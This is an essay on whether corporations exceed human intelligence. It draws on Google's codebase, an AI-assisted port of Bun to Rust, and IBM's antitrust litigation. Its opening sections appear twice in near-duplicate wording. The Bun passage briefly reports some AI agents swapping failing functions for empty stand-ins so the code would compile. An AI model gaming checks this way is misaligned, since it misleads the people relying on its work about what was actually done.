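# Do large corporations exceed human intelligence? The evidence from giant codebases and litigation

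## The claim, the objection and what "exceeding human intelligence" could mean

Writers on artificial intelligence have argued since at least the late 1990s over whether a large company is more intelligent than a human being. A corporation here means a company considered as a single working system of people, procedures, records and tools. Two kinds of corporate work make the question a serious one, because no single person could do either. Technology companies maintain software with billions of lines of code (Google's had reached about two billion by 2015), and thousands of programmers change it while it is in use. Large companies also fight lawsuits that last for years, in which teams of lawyers draw on decades of precedent and on more documents than one lawyer could read.

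Some people conclude that corporations already exceed human intelligence. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The corporation does X, where X is maintaining the codebase or conducting the lawsuit.
2. No individual could do X.
3. Doing X takes intelligence.
4. Therefore the corporation is more intelligent than any individual.

Premise 1 is an observation. Premise 2 is also true, but "could" is ambiguous. A person may be unable to do a job because it would take longer than a lifetime, or because they couldn't do it however long they had. An engineer who could understand any single file in the codebase, but would need several lifetimes to get through them all, is limited by time. If that is the only reason no individual could do X, we learn a lot from premise 2 about the size of the job but little about intelligence.

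A smaller difficulty with premise 3 is that part of what a corporation does with its code and case files is storage and bookkeeping. Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that people once regarded feats of memory and numerical calculation as hallmarks of intelligence, but that such tasks are now trivial for machines and no longer seem to test intelligence. Somebody must still decide what the software should do next or which line of precedent to argue from, so the premise still holds if X means that part of the work.

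Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow without a fourth. The argument must also assume that anything that does an intelligent task a person cannot do is more intelligent than that person. We do not accept this when comparing individuals. An interpreter can negotiate a contract in Hungarian and a physicist who speaks no Hungarian cannot, but we do not infer that the interpreter is more intelligent.

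The best-known reply to the argument takes a different line, and attacks the conclusion directly. It turns on the corporation's components, meaning any parts that do some of its cognitive work, whether employees, outside lawyers or pieces of software. In the same form, this component objection is:

1. Each component of the corporation works only at human level.
2. No system is more intelligent than its most intelligent component.
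3. Therefore the corporation is not more intelligent than a human being.

In short, the objection is that a company can do more work than one person but is not more intelligent. Premise 1 needs a small correction, since ordinary software can find a phrase in a million files faster than any person. The objector presumably means that no component has a *general* intelligence above the human range. A critic would challenge Premise 2, which is a principle about wholes and parts.

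Someone who raises the component objection can still accept that the corporation does X, that no individual could do X, and that X takes intelligence. The two sides disagree about the phrase "more intelligent", which can mean at least three things.

### Output, ability and general intelligence

The weakest reading is that a corporation has greater output than a person, meaning that it does more cognitive work in a given time. A stronger reading is that it has greater ability at some cognitive tasks, so it produces better results, not just more of them. The strongest reading is that it has greater general intelligence and does better than a person across all tasks that require thought.

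A corporation can produce more than any person without having greater general intelligence. A firm of 200 tax preparers who each complete 100 returns in a season would file 20,000, more than any person could. But each return would be one preparer's work and show about as much skill as that preparer has. If a client asked the firm to find the flaw in a mathematical proof or diagnose a rash, it would do as well as whichever employee knew most about the subject, and probably worse than any competent mathematician or doctor.

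"More hands" describes the tax firm exactly, but it seems a poor description of an aircraft manufacturer. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an encyclopedia-style article comparing companies with advanced AI, judges that the best passenger aircraft Boeing could design is likely to be far superior to the best that one of its engineers could design alone. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, and the article doesn't specify how long the lone engineer gets. But if it is right for any realistic length of time, Boeing is better at designing aircraft as well as more productive. Boeing would not necessarily have greater general intelligence, however. The same article puts companies at or around human level, sometimes below it, on work that many people cannot usefully do in parallel.

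So the codebase and the lawsuit are almost enough on their own to show greater output. Showing more than that requires looking at how the work is divided and whether the combined result is better than what one mind would have produced.

### Which humans are the comparison?

The argument's conclusion mentions "any individual", and this too needs pinning down. There are three baselines in play, and people slide between them.

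The typical-person baseline compares the corporation with one ordinary competent individual, while the best-person baseline compares it with the most able individual. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft that sets out to play the board game Go in 2010, some years before programs could beat the top professionals. The company can find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, so it would crush a typical opponent. But it would probably not play very far above the level of its own best player, so the world champion would beat it. The company therefore exceeds human ability on the typical-person baseline but not on the best-person baseline.

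Read literally, "more intelligent than any individual" means more intelligent than even the best person. I suspect much of the argument's appeal comes from comparing the corporation with a typical person, because readers naturally picture themselves alone in front of the two billion lines of code.

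## The claim, the objection and what "exceeding human intelligence" could mean

Writers on artificial intelligence have argued since at least the late 1990s over whether a large company is more intelligent than a human being. Here, a corporation means a company considered as one working system of people, procedures, records and tools. The question is worth taking seriously because corporations do at least two kinds of work that no single person could do. Technology companies maintain software with billions of lines of code (Google had about two billion by 2015), which thousands of programmers change while it is in use. Large companies also conduct lawsuits that last for years, in which teams of lawyers draw on decades of precedent and more documents than one lawyer could read.

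Some people conclude that corporations already exceed human intelligence. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The corporation does X, where X is maintaining the codebase or conducting the lawsuit.
2. No individual could do X.
3. Doing X takes intelligence.
4. Therefore the corporation is more intelligent than any individual.

Premise 1 is plain observation. Premise 2 is also true, but "could" is ambiguous. A person may be unable to do a job because life is too short, or because the job is beyond them however long they have. An engineer who could follow any single file in the codebase, but would need several lifetimes to get through them all, lacks only time. If lack of time is the only reason no individual could do X, we learn a good deal from the premise about the size of the job but little about intelligence.

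Premise 3 has a smaller difficulty. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) observe in *Universal Intelligence* that people once regarded feats of memory and numerical calculation as hallmarks of intelligence, but that such tasks are now trivial for machines and no longer seem to test intelligence. Part of what a corporation does with its code and case files is storage and bookkeeping of this kind. But somebody must still decide what the software should do next, or which line of precedent to argue from, so this difficulty doesn't affect the premise if X means those decisions.

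Even if we grant all three premises, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that whatever does an intelligent task a person cannot do is more intelligent than that person. Nobody accepts this assumption when comparing individuals. An interpreter can negotiate a contract in Hungarian and a physicist who speaks no Hungarian cannot, but we do not infer that the interpreter is more intelligent.

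A common reply leaves the premises alone and attacks the conclusion directly. It turns on the corporation's components, meaning any parts that do some of its cognitive work, whether employees, outside lawyers or pieces of software. In the same form, this component objection is:

1. Each component of the corporation works only at human level.
2. No system is more intelligent than its most intelligent component.
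3. Therefore the corporation is not more intelligent than a human being.

In short, the objection is that a company can do more work than a person but isn't more intelligent. Premise 1 needs a small correction, since ordinary software can find a phrase in a million files faster than any person. The objector presumably means that no component has a *general* intelligence above the human range. A critic would instead challenge Premise 2, which is a principle about wholes and parts.

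Someone who makes the component objection can accept that the corporation does X, that no individual could do X, and that X takes intelligence. The two sides disagree about the meaning of "more intelligent", which can have at least three meanings.

### Output, ability and general intelligence

The weakest reading of the claim is that a corporation has greater output than a person, meaning it does more cognitive work in a given time. A stronger reading is that it has greater ability at some cognitive tasks, so its results are better as well as more numerous. The strongest reading is that it has greater general intelligence and does better than a person across the whole range of tasks that require thought.

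A corporation can produce more than any person without having greater general intelligence. An imaginary firm of 200 tax preparers, each completing 100 returns in a season, would file 20,000 returns, which no person could do alone. Yet each return would be one preparer's work, and about as good as that preparer. If a client asked the firm to find the flaw in a mathematical proof or diagnose a rash, it would do as well as the employee who knew most about the subject, and probably worse than any competent mathematician or doctor.

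"More hands" describes the tax firm exactly, but it seems a poor description of an aircraft manufacturer. Arbital's article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* judges that the best passenger aircraft Boeing could design is likely to be far superior to the best that one of its engineers could design alone. Nobody has measured this, and the comparison doesn't specify how long the engineer would have. But if it holds for any realistic length of time, Boeing is better at designing aircraft as well as more productive. That would not show that Boeing has greater general intelligence. The same article puts companies somewhere between below-human and high-human level on work that is hard to divide among many people.

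The codebase and the lawsuit are almost enough on their own to show greater output. Showing anything more requires looking at how the work is divided and whether the combined result is better than what one mind would have produced.

### Which humans are the comparison?

The phrase "any individual" in the argument's conclusion also needs defining, because it could refer to several baselines that are easy to confuse.

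The typical-person baseline compares the corporation with one ordinary competent individual, and the best-person baseline compares it with the most able individual. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft that sets out to play the board game Go in 2010, some years before programs could beat the top professionals. The company can find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves. It would then easily beat a typical opponent, but it would probably not play very far above the level of its own best player, so the world champion would beat it. The company would therefore exceed human ability at Go on the typical-person baseline but not on the best-person baseline.

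The claim that a corporation is "more intelligent than any individual" literally compares it with the most capable person. Much of the claim's appeal may come from comparing the corporation with a typical person, since readers naturally picture themselves alone in front of the two billion lines of code.

Both of these comparisons are also lopsided because they set thousands of people against one, which gives the corporation thousands of times as many hours of thought. The equal-numbers baseline removes that advantage by comparing the corporation with the same number of people working separately for the same time. Two hundred tax preparers in separate offices would file the same 20,000 returns as the firm, so the firm would have no lead. Two hundred engineers who each tried to design an airliner alone would presumably produce 200 bad airliners, which couldn't be combined into a good one. The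 company would then keep its lead because of how it organises the work.

A reader's comment under AISafety.info's introductory article *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes much the same distinction, between many minds that run in parallel without communicating and minds whose work somebody has organised. The commenter conjectures that clever enough organisation might produce deeper or even faster thought than the individual members are capable of, but says it is unclear how far this idea can be taken.

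The equal-numbers baseline requires a decision about how to score the separate people. It makes sense to add up their output for tax returns, to take the best single attempt for an aircraft design or a game of Go, and perhaps to take the average for an estimate of next year's sales. A corporation might beat the average of 200 independent estimates but lose to the best of them, so a claim that "the group did better" means little without the scoring rule.

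The right baseline depends on the question. Someone being sued by a corporation has reason to care about the typical-person comparison. Only the best-person comparison can show whether anything now on earth out-thinks the ablest people. A manager who wants to know what the organisation adds to its staff needs the equal-numbers comparison.

### What the sources mean by intelligence

Legg and Hutter based their definition of intelligence on what ten well-known definitions from psychologists had in common. In nearly all of them, intelligence belongs to an individual dealing with an external environment. It involves success, which implies a goal. The stress on learning and adaptation implies that the environment holds situations the individual could not have foreseen. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments",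 where *environments* covers situations, tasks and problems of every sort. A more recent survey, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), ranks this definition among the closest that researchers have come to a consensus.

Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, without listing those capacities or requiring any particular hardware. A corporation is therefore a fair candidate, and one can assess it by how well it performs. But the range of tasks it can do matters as much as how well it does each one, and superhuman results at both maintaining a codebase and litigation would still leave most of that range untested. If a corporation beats people at some tasks and loses to them at others, an overall ranking depends on how much each task counts, and Legg and Hutter call the weighting of different areas a fundamental problem.

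They also deny that knowledge is enough for intelligence. They discuss a 1921 definition that equates intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge possessed, and ask whether a library would then be intelligent. On their view, information counts only if the agent can use it effectively for some purpose. By that standard, a company's archive of old cases adds to its intelligence in the lawsuit only if its lawyers can find the right case and build an argument on it.

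Legg and Hutter suggest that the speed of learning also matters. An agent that solves a hard problem at once may be relying on experience, and one that solves it only in the very long run may have just tried an enormous number of possibilities. They suggest that intelligence is the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as the problem allows. On this view, a codebase that a company has built up over decades is awkward evidence, because it shows a great deal of accumulated experience but does not by itself show how fast the company would learn something new. The psychologist Raymond Cattell drew a related distinction between fluid intelligence, a flexible ability to deal with problems, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skills that a person has acquired. Giant codebases and litigation look like strong evidence of something resembling crystallized intelligence, but other evidence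 would be needed to show the fluid kind.

All this assumes that a corporation is an agent. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that it is, using a standard AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment and acts on it. Corporations have goals, make plans and spend resources to carry them out. He allows that a tiny company is hardly distinguishable from its founders, but argues that a large one is distinct from them. His evidence is that Apple fired Steve Jobs, which it could not have done if the two had been the same agent.

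Legal personhood doesn't settle whether corporations exceed human intelligence. Chesterman (2026) explains in *From Slaves to Synths?* that states choose what to grant it to, and they have granted it to temples in India and a river in New Zealand as well as to companies.

Some definitions are harder for a corporation to meet. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which combines the best-person baseline with the demand for general intelligence. He granted that companies can do things "of which no individual human is capable", but denied that they are superintelligences because they do much worse than a human brain in many fields and are not intellects at all. Evidence could in principle overturn the first reason, which is about performance.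 The second is about what kind of thing a company is, so evidence from codebases and litigation would not settle it.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

In his later book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom divided the idea into three forms. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to *Speed superintelligence*, a glossary entry on the EA Forum discussion site. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that work together. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, it is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done in parallel, and it improves when members are added or better organised. A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot, on the model of the gap between humans and other animals, but it is not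 necessarily faster or better at the things humans can do.

Premise 2 of the original argument, that no individual could do X, can sound like a description of quality superintelligence because "could" is ambiguous. It may mean that an individual lacks the time to do X, or that she would fail however much time she had. A chimpanzee could not work through a page of algebra even with more time or more chimpanzees to help. If the engineer at the codebase lacks only hours, no comparable gap separates her from the corporation that employs her.

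The reading-group notes compare intelligence to baking, where a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. But collective intelligence may not belong on the same list as speed and quality, according to the notes, because combining many minds seems to be a means of thinking faster or better rather than a separate way of being more intelligent. If so, calling a corporation a collective intelligence describes how it works but not what it gains by working that way.

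Corporations plainly come closest to the collective form, as AISafety.info also says, but Bostrom sets the bar for a collective *superintelligence* well above them. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, he requires the system's overall performance across many very general domains to vastly outstrip that of any current cognitive system. Today's corporations are themselves current systems, so they would fail this test more or less by definition, even if every one of them were cleverer than every human being. Bostrom ties the threshold to the early twenty-first century, and allows that present-day humanity might already be approaching it by the standards of the Pleistocene. His definition compares a system with the groups that exist now, so it can't be used to judge how those groups compare with a single person.

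## What a codebase of two billion lines shows

Google's codebase is the usual example of software too big for one person. *Why Google Stores Billions of Lines of Code in a Single Repository*, by Google engineers Potvin and Levenberg (2016), describes the shared repository that holds nearly all of the company's source code and the history of every change to it. In January 2015, the repository contained about two billion lines of code in nine million source files. More than 25,000 developers used it, and on a typical workday they made 16,000 changes while automated systems made another 24,000. Potvin guessed that it was the largest codebase in the world, according to The Next Web's *Google's codebase spans 2 billion lines* (2015).

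Google's later descriptions are vaguer. *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (2025), by Christopher, Crossan and colleagues at Google, refers to a "multi-billion line codebase" without giving a count. The total has probably grown since 2015, but two billion remains the last exact official figure.

### How many working lives is that?

Suppose a programmer finishes 50 lines of code a day, allowing for design, testing, corrections and meetings. If she works 220 days a year for 40 years, she will write 50 × 220 × 40 = 440,000 lines in her career. Two billion lines would take about 4,500 such careers.

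The 50 lines are an assumption, but Potvin and Levenberg's figures allow a rough check. In 2014 Google's developers changed about 15 million lines a week, not counting automated changes and generated files. Spread over 25,000 people, that is 600 lines a week each, or 120 a day. Programmers rewrite the same lines repeatedly, so 50 finished lines a day seems roughly right. Even at 120 a day, the codebase would take about 1,900 careers to write.

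Reading code is faster than writing it, but a person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would still need about 69,400 days, or 316 working years, to read two billion lines. Nobody can follow unfamiliar code that quickly, so the actual time would be longer.

These figures seem to support the suspicion that an individual lacks only time, but there are two complications. The first is that the code keeps changing. Our reader gets through 144,000 lines in a five-day week, during which her colleagues change 15 million, so she would fall further behind every week even if she were immortal. Here she lacks speed, and would roughly keep up if she could read a hundred times faster. Bostrom's speed superintelligence could therefore overcome this difficulty without thinking any better than she does.

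The second complication is memory. After three centuries of reading, she would have forgotten most of what she read in the first, and a longer life wouldn't help. If maintaining the codebase required keeping all of it in mind at once, no human could do it, however long they lived. But the way Google's engineers change the code suggests that no one needs to keep it all in mind.

### How one change gets in

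An engineer who wants to fix how a map displays distances opens a workspace, which lets her browse the whole repository but stores only the files she edits. Potvin and Levenberg report that an average workspace contains fewer than ten files.

She makes her correction, tests it and sends it for review. Automated checks look for errors and run some of the tests that her change might affect. Another developer comments on the change's design, complexity, naming and so on, and she revises it until the reviewer is satisfied. She also needs approval from an owner of the directory she is changing. Every directory in the repository has owners, usually the developers who work on that project, and they decide whether a change suits their part of the code. Once she has both approvals and the remaining tests pass, she can commit the change, adding it to the single shared version that nearly everybody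 at Google works from. Other developers can use her new code immediately.

Her correction may still break something in a part of the repository she has never seen. *Speculative Testing at Google with Transition Prediction* (Kondareddy, Azad and colleagues, 2025) explains that Google limits testing before a commit because running every test would take too long and use too many machines. Instead, Google periodically picks a recent version of the code and runs every test that could have been affected by changes since the last round. A broken test takes one to two hours to show up. A program then searches the recent changes for the one that caused the failure, and another program can undo that change automatically if it has broken at least ten things. The engineer may not learn of her mistake for four hours or more.

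Such mistakes are common. Kondareddy and colleagues counted about 20,000 distinct breakages in three months of data. They also checked by hand more than 250 changes that the system had undone during a trial, and found that it had misidentified the cause in five cases. So Google's engineers regularly break code they don't understand, and the company copes by finding the damage within hours rather than relying on any engineer to foresee all the effects of a change.

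### What holds the code together

Nobody in this process needs to understand the whole codebase. The author knows a few files, the owner knows a directory, and the reviewer needs to understand only the change. Tests supply much of the remaining knowledge, since they record what earlier programmers expected the code to do. An engineer can change a function whose author left ten years ago and find out from a failed test that something else relied on its old behaviour.

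In *Large-Scale Changes*, a chapter of Google's book about its software engineering, Wright contrasts this with what Google's engineers call a "haunted graveyard", a system so old or obscure that nobody dares to touch it. His remedy is thorough testing, which takes a great deal of effort. Uber, for example, had 97.2 million lines in the programming language Go, and 37.9 million of them, nearly two fifths, were tests, according to *DR.FIX* (2025), a paper about automatic bug repair at the company.

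Google's engineers also rely on a tool called Kythe, which maps the links between parts of the code and shows them where a particular function is used. Before removing an old function, they can confirm that nothing in the repository still depends on it. No employee could establish this by reading, so the company can do something that an unaided person can't. But this is closer to looking something up than to solving a problem, so Legg and Hutter's warning about feats of memory and calculation applies.

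With the map and the tests, a small team can edit code throughout the company. Wright describes how the team can replace an outdated function that hundreds of thousands of lines use. It writes a rule for the replacement, and a program applies the rule wherever the function occurs. Another program, called Rosie, splits the resulting change into small pieces, tests each piece separately, sends it to a suitable reviewer and commits it after approval. The team never learns what most of the affected products do. Wright wants the human effort of preparing such a change to stay about the same as the repository grows.

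This is a good example of a decomposable task, meaning that people can split it into pieces small enough for one person and then combine the results. The Google case is impressive largely because the company has worked so hard to make its tasks decomposable.

That work also lets specialists improve programs that other people wrote, which would not happen if the same number of programmers worked separately. Twenty-five thousand people working separately at 50 lines a day would still write two billion lines in a little over seven years, but their programs would not share libraries, and an expert's improvement to one would do nothing for the others. At Google, a team that looks after compilers (the programs that translate source code into instructions a computer can run) tuned the default settings for everyone. Between 2014 and 2015, the processor time used to clear unused memory fell by more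 than half for all the company's Java developers. In this case, the company therefore beats the equal-numbers baseline on quality.

There is less evidence that anyone or anything understands the codebase as a whole. Potvin and Levenberg admit that teams often link programs without considering the overall structure, which makes later cleanup more error-prone. They also say that developers continue to update and maintain abandoned projects that remain in the repository. A programmer working alone on a small project would probably notice that she was maintaining code nobody wanted.

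Because of its size, Google has also lost a lone programmer's ability to rename a function everywhere in the program in one step. Wright says that the largest change Google can make in a single step has shrunk as the codebase and the number of engineers have grown, because bigger changes are harder to test and more likely to conflict with other people's work. This is one form of coordination overhead, which models of group work describe more generally.

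### What the line count leaves out

The argument from the codebase depends heavily on the figure of two billion lines, which measures volume but indicates little about difficulty. Christopher and colleagues studied a project to make Google's software run on a second family of processors, which involved 38,156 commits. Nineteen of these accounted for 32.4% of all the lines changed, and all nineteen were trivial. One deleted 57,000 lines belonging to a tool that nobody used any more. Twelve other commits corrected code that relied on wrong assumptions about memory and about operations running at the same time. Programmers generally find bugs of this sort very hard to track down, yet the corrections came to 49 lines in total.

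The engineers on this project had expected something much harder. Some thought that moving such large and mature programs would be a "herculean task". Most of the problems needed simple fixes, but there were a great many of them, and 84% of the commits dealt with the files that control how software is built and released. The full job covered more than 100,000 packages, so even talking to every team would have been impractical. The company had moved about 30,000 packages when the paper appeared.

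The two billion lines also cover many products. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, notes that keeping the code in one repository doesn't make it one monolithic program. *Taming the Variants*, another paper on testing at Google, used data from 44,000 projects. Two billion lines spread evenly over that many projects would be about 45,000 lines each, or roughly four years' work for the programmer in the earlier calculation. This average is crude, because the two figures come from different years and some projects are far larger than others, but it suggests that many of the projects are of quite ordinary size. For comparison, the medians in *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of 4,225 industrial code repositories, are 14,157 lines and five contributors per repository.

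Some single products do exceed what one person could write. The Next Web put Google's codebase at about 40 times the size of Microsoft's Windows XP and 100 times that of Facebook's main app, which implies roughly 50 million lines for Windows XP and 20 million for the app. At 440,000 lines a career, Windows XP would have needed more than a hundred careers. Claims about what no individual could do should rest on products like these, since adding Gmail to Maps makes the total bigger without making either harder to write.

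Building software on this scale also doesn't require a corporation. Potvin and Levenberg put the kernel, the central part of the free operating system Linux, at about 15 million lines in 40,000 files. That is 34 careers' worth. Many companies pay people to work on the kernel, but no single company owns or directs it. Its contributors, too, make different people responsible for different parts of the code, and those people review changes before accepting them. Google's repository was more than a hundred times larger, and its staff changed as many lines in a week as the whole kernel contained. But if the kernel is already beyond any individual, the ability to build such things belongs to organised groups in general, including those that aren't companies.

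The daily changes also raise a problem for the component objection. Automated systems made 24,000 of the 40,000 changes, or 60%, so even in 2015 the company's components were not all human, and some worked far faster than a person could. This doesn't make them clever, since Wright says that most of Google's large-scale changes have almost no effect on what the software does, and a person had usually decided what the program should find and what should replace it. The objector can't say that people did all the work, but can still say that they did nearly all the thinking. Whether such tools count as part of the company's mind is a question for the discussion of the objection.

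### When software writes the software

The objector's position has since become harder to maintain. Google's chief executive announced in April 2026 that AI now generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers then approve it (Pichai 2026, *Cloud Next '26*). The share was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Pichai added that engineers and AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal with limited supervision) had together completed a complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have done a year before.

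Pichai was promoting Google's cloud products, and he didn't explain how the company decides that AI has generated a line. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) described his claims about speed as "pretty impossible to fact-check". The percentage is another measure of volume, and it covers only new code. If the easiest three quarters of the lines now come from AI, engineers may still be doing most of the difficult work. But these systems do more than follow a replacement rule that a person has written, so the description of a corporation as many human minds working together no longer fits Google very well.

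The same tools also change what an individual can do. A project that the programmer Jarred Sumner described in July 2026 somewhat weakens the premise, which seemed safe in 2015, that no individual could do the corporation's work. Sumner created Bun, a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript software. Bun consisted largely of 535,496 lines in a programming language called Zig, and he wanted to move it to Rust, a language that rules out some common memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that he did this in 11 days by supervising up to 64 copies of the AI model Claude at a time. At list prices the computation would have cost about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, and he used a then-unreleased version of the model.

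He first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig into Rust, and had other copies of Claude work out how each piece of data should be handled in memory. After a trial on three files, he set the agents to work on all 1,448. One copy translated a file and two others reviewed the result. The reviewers saw only the change, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to find reasons why it was wrong. Another copy then made the corrections.

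None of the new code worked at first. Once the agents resolved some circular dependencies between its parts, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which they divided among themselves and fixed. They then worked through the failing tests until Bun's entire test suite passed on all six platforms it supports.

Sumner mostly supervised. Early on, the agents interfered with each other's files, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when functions wouldn't compile, some agents replaced them with empty stand-ins, so he told the reviewers to reject such workarounds. He also read much of the code alongside the original.

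Some outside evidence indicates that the ported code is in use. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, searched his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files, including parts of Bun. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the port introduced, all of which his team has since fixed.

At 50 lines a day, one programmer would take almost 49 years to write 535,496 lines. Sumner's port took 11 days, but he estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, or three years of labour in total. That is far less than 49 years because a port starts from a finished program. Sumner and his colleagues had already decided what Bun should do and how its parts should fit together, and the translation followed the original closely. They also had a test suite with more than a million checks that doesn't depend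 on the language Bun is written in, so the agents could measure their progress at any time. The port shows little about choosing what to build next, which is part of maintaining a codebase and often has no such test of whether the choice was right. About a fifth of Bun was in a third language, C++, which the port did not cover.

The Bun port can still count as an individual's work, even though its sixty-four agents, divided into authors and reviewers who must satisfy a shared set of tests, resemble a small software company with one human employee. The definition of a corporation includes its tools, so a fair comparison lets the individual use tools too. On those terms, an individual can now do some work that used to need a team. Only 7.6% of the repositories in *CIDR* have more than 500,000 lines, so Bun is larger than most industrial codebases. One engineer may now be enough for a port with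 good tests.

Translating two billion lines is still a long way off. That is more than 3,700 times the size of Bun, so at 11 days for each Bun-sized part, the work would take one engineer about 112 years without a break and cost over $600 million. At that rate, a hundred engineers would need a little over a year, if all the code had tests as thorough as Bun's and could be divided as neatly. Even then, they would have translated only a frozen copy, because Google's developers would have kept changing the original.

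## What a corporation's capacity for litigation shows

A lawsuit tests a corporation differently from a codebase because an opponent tries to defeat the corporation's arguments, and those arguments have to persuade a judge or jury. The judge or jury must be able to follow them, whereas Google's engineers can rely on a program that none of them fully understands, as long as it passes its tests.

### The work in a large lawsuit

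Before a large American lawsuit comes to trial, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and question its witnesses. The lawyers then build an argument from this material and from earlier court decisions, set it out in a written brief, and defend it in court. Some of these jobs can be divided among many people, while others depend heavily on one person.

| Task | Can many people share it? | Whose judgement does it end in? |
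|---|---|---|
| Finding precedent | Yes, since researchers can take separate questions | The lawyer who picks the line of cases to rely on |
| Reviewing documents | Yes, almost completely | The senior lawyer who picks the few that matter |
| Preparing experts and witnesses | Partly, since different lawyers can take different witnesses | The lawyer who asks the questions and the witness who answers |
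| Choosing a strategy | Only the research behind it | The person in charge of the case, or a very small group |
| Writing the brief | Partly, since different authors can draft sections | The lead author, who makes the argument consistent |
| Arguing in court | Only the preparation | The lawyer on their feet |

Document review is the easiest of these tasks to divide. If a company must check a million documents and a lawyer can judge 50 an hour, the work takes 20,000 hours, or ten years for one lawyer working 2,000 hours a year. A hundred reviewers would need 200 hours each, or five 40-hour weeks. The extra people multiply throughput, the amount of work finished in a given time, by a hundred. They don't reduce latency, the time one item takes, because each document still takes 72 seconds to judge. They also don't read any document more perceptively than the lone lawyer would.

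Together, the hundred reviewers may miss things that the lone lawyer would notice. Two letters might look harmless separately but prove something when read together. If the company deals out the documents at random, there is only about a 1% chance that both letters will go to the same reviewer. The lone lawyer would see both, though perhaps nine years apart, and she might have forgotten the first by then. A well-run team reduces the problem by giving related documents to the same person and keeping a shared index of names, dates and subjects. This coordination helps the team beat the equal-numbers baseline of a hundred lawyers who each spend five weeks on the case separately. Each of those lawyers would know a hundredth of the evidence, and none could write a competent brief.

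Questioning a witness is harder to divide among many people. Tech Monitor describes a case involving IBM in which an opposing lawyer named Levy had a document that nobody could explain. He showed it to a witness, Rizzo, on the off chance that he could, and Rizzo thought he recognised his own handwriting. Rizzo's exact words became important at the trial three months later. More reviewers would not have helped Levy, because the answer was in Rizzo's memory rather than in the files.

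Oral argument is close to a serial task, one whose steps must happen in order, so extra people do little to speed it up. The judge's second question depends on the answer to the first, and one lawyer has to give both answers. But colleagues can help a lot beforehand. *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (Szmer, Songer and Bowie, 2016) suggests that larger legal teams are better at anticipating counterarguments and researching the law, and can rehearse the argument in mock hearings. An advocate may therefore have better answers than she could have worked out alone. In this respect, colleagues help more in litigation than in Arbital's example of a company playing Go, where the other players could add little to the best player's moves.

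### *United States v. IBM*

The US Justice Department's case against IBM shows how much work litigation can involve. The department sued in January 1969, alleging that IBM had monopolised or tried to monopolise the market for general-purpose computers. The trial began in May 1975, and the department withdrew the case as without merit in January 1982. By then, according to History of Information's *The Antitrust Case, U.S. v. IBM, is Tried and Eventually Withdrawn*, more than 950 witnesses had given evidence, 87 of them in court, and the two sides had submitted tens of thousands of exhibits. The transcript ran to more than 104,000 pages. A *Memorandum and Order* by Edelstein, the judge in the case, records that IBM offered about 500 documents in evidence on one day in September 1978.

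The lawyers had to search far more material than they put before the judge. In a separate suit against IBM by Control Data, a rival computer maker, a court ordered IBM to produce about 17 million pages within three months. Brennek's *IBM-CDC Antitrust Drama* takes this figure second-hand from a later court decision, so it may not be exact. At 200 pages an hour, 170 people would have to work full time to read that many pages in three months.

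Control Data's legal staff spent four years building a computerised index to IBM's documents. The government's lawyers also wanted to use the index, but Control Data destroyed it when it settled with IBM in 1973. The settlement thus deprived IBM's opponents of knowledge that IBM could not have taken from them by arguing in court.

Even in a case this large, an individual could grasp some of the central questions, such as how to define the market. According to Time, an expert named Diebold complained that the government's definition of "general purpose" computers left IBM with only eight competitors in 1969 and four later, although he had counted about 300 new entrants. Staal, a government lawyer, replied that the other companies did not make general-purpose computers. Thousands of exhibits might bear on this dispute, but somebody still had to decide which definition made sense.

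That person would have been Edelstein, who heard the case without a jury. He never had to rule, because William Baxter, the new head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, reviewed the case and decided to drop it after two large organisations had worked on it for thirteen years.

One person could also have read the whole trial record. At 40 pages of transcript an hour, this would take 2,600 hours, or about 16 working months. The record had to be manageable because a judge was supposed to decide the case from it. This requirement limits how far a corporation can exceed human understanding in court, because even if its lawyers find an argument that no individual would have found, they must explain it to a judge.

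The case is also poor evidence about how a corporation compares with a person, because IBM's opponent was the federal government. IBM showed that it could hold out against an even larger organisation. To find out how companies fare against individuals, we need to look at many ordinary lawsuits.

### The advantages of going to court often

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, by the legal scholar Marc Galanter (1974), offers a theory of why companies should do well in such cases. Galanter distinguishes "one-shotters", who rarely go to court, such as accident victims, from "repeat players", who fight many similar cases over time, such as the insurance companies those victims sue. His ideal repeat player expects more cases in future, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. Most repeat players are larger and richer than their opponents, but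 he treats experience and wealth as separate. For example, an alcoholic whom the police arrest every month is also a repeat player, but gains almost nothing from it.

Galanter lists nine advantages that repeat players have in litigation, and describes his claims as speculative. Several of the advantages come from ordinary experience. A repeat player writes the contract and keeps the records before any dispute arises. It has specialists at hand, so each new case costs little to start. Its staff get to know the court's staff, and opponents learn to take its threats seriously.

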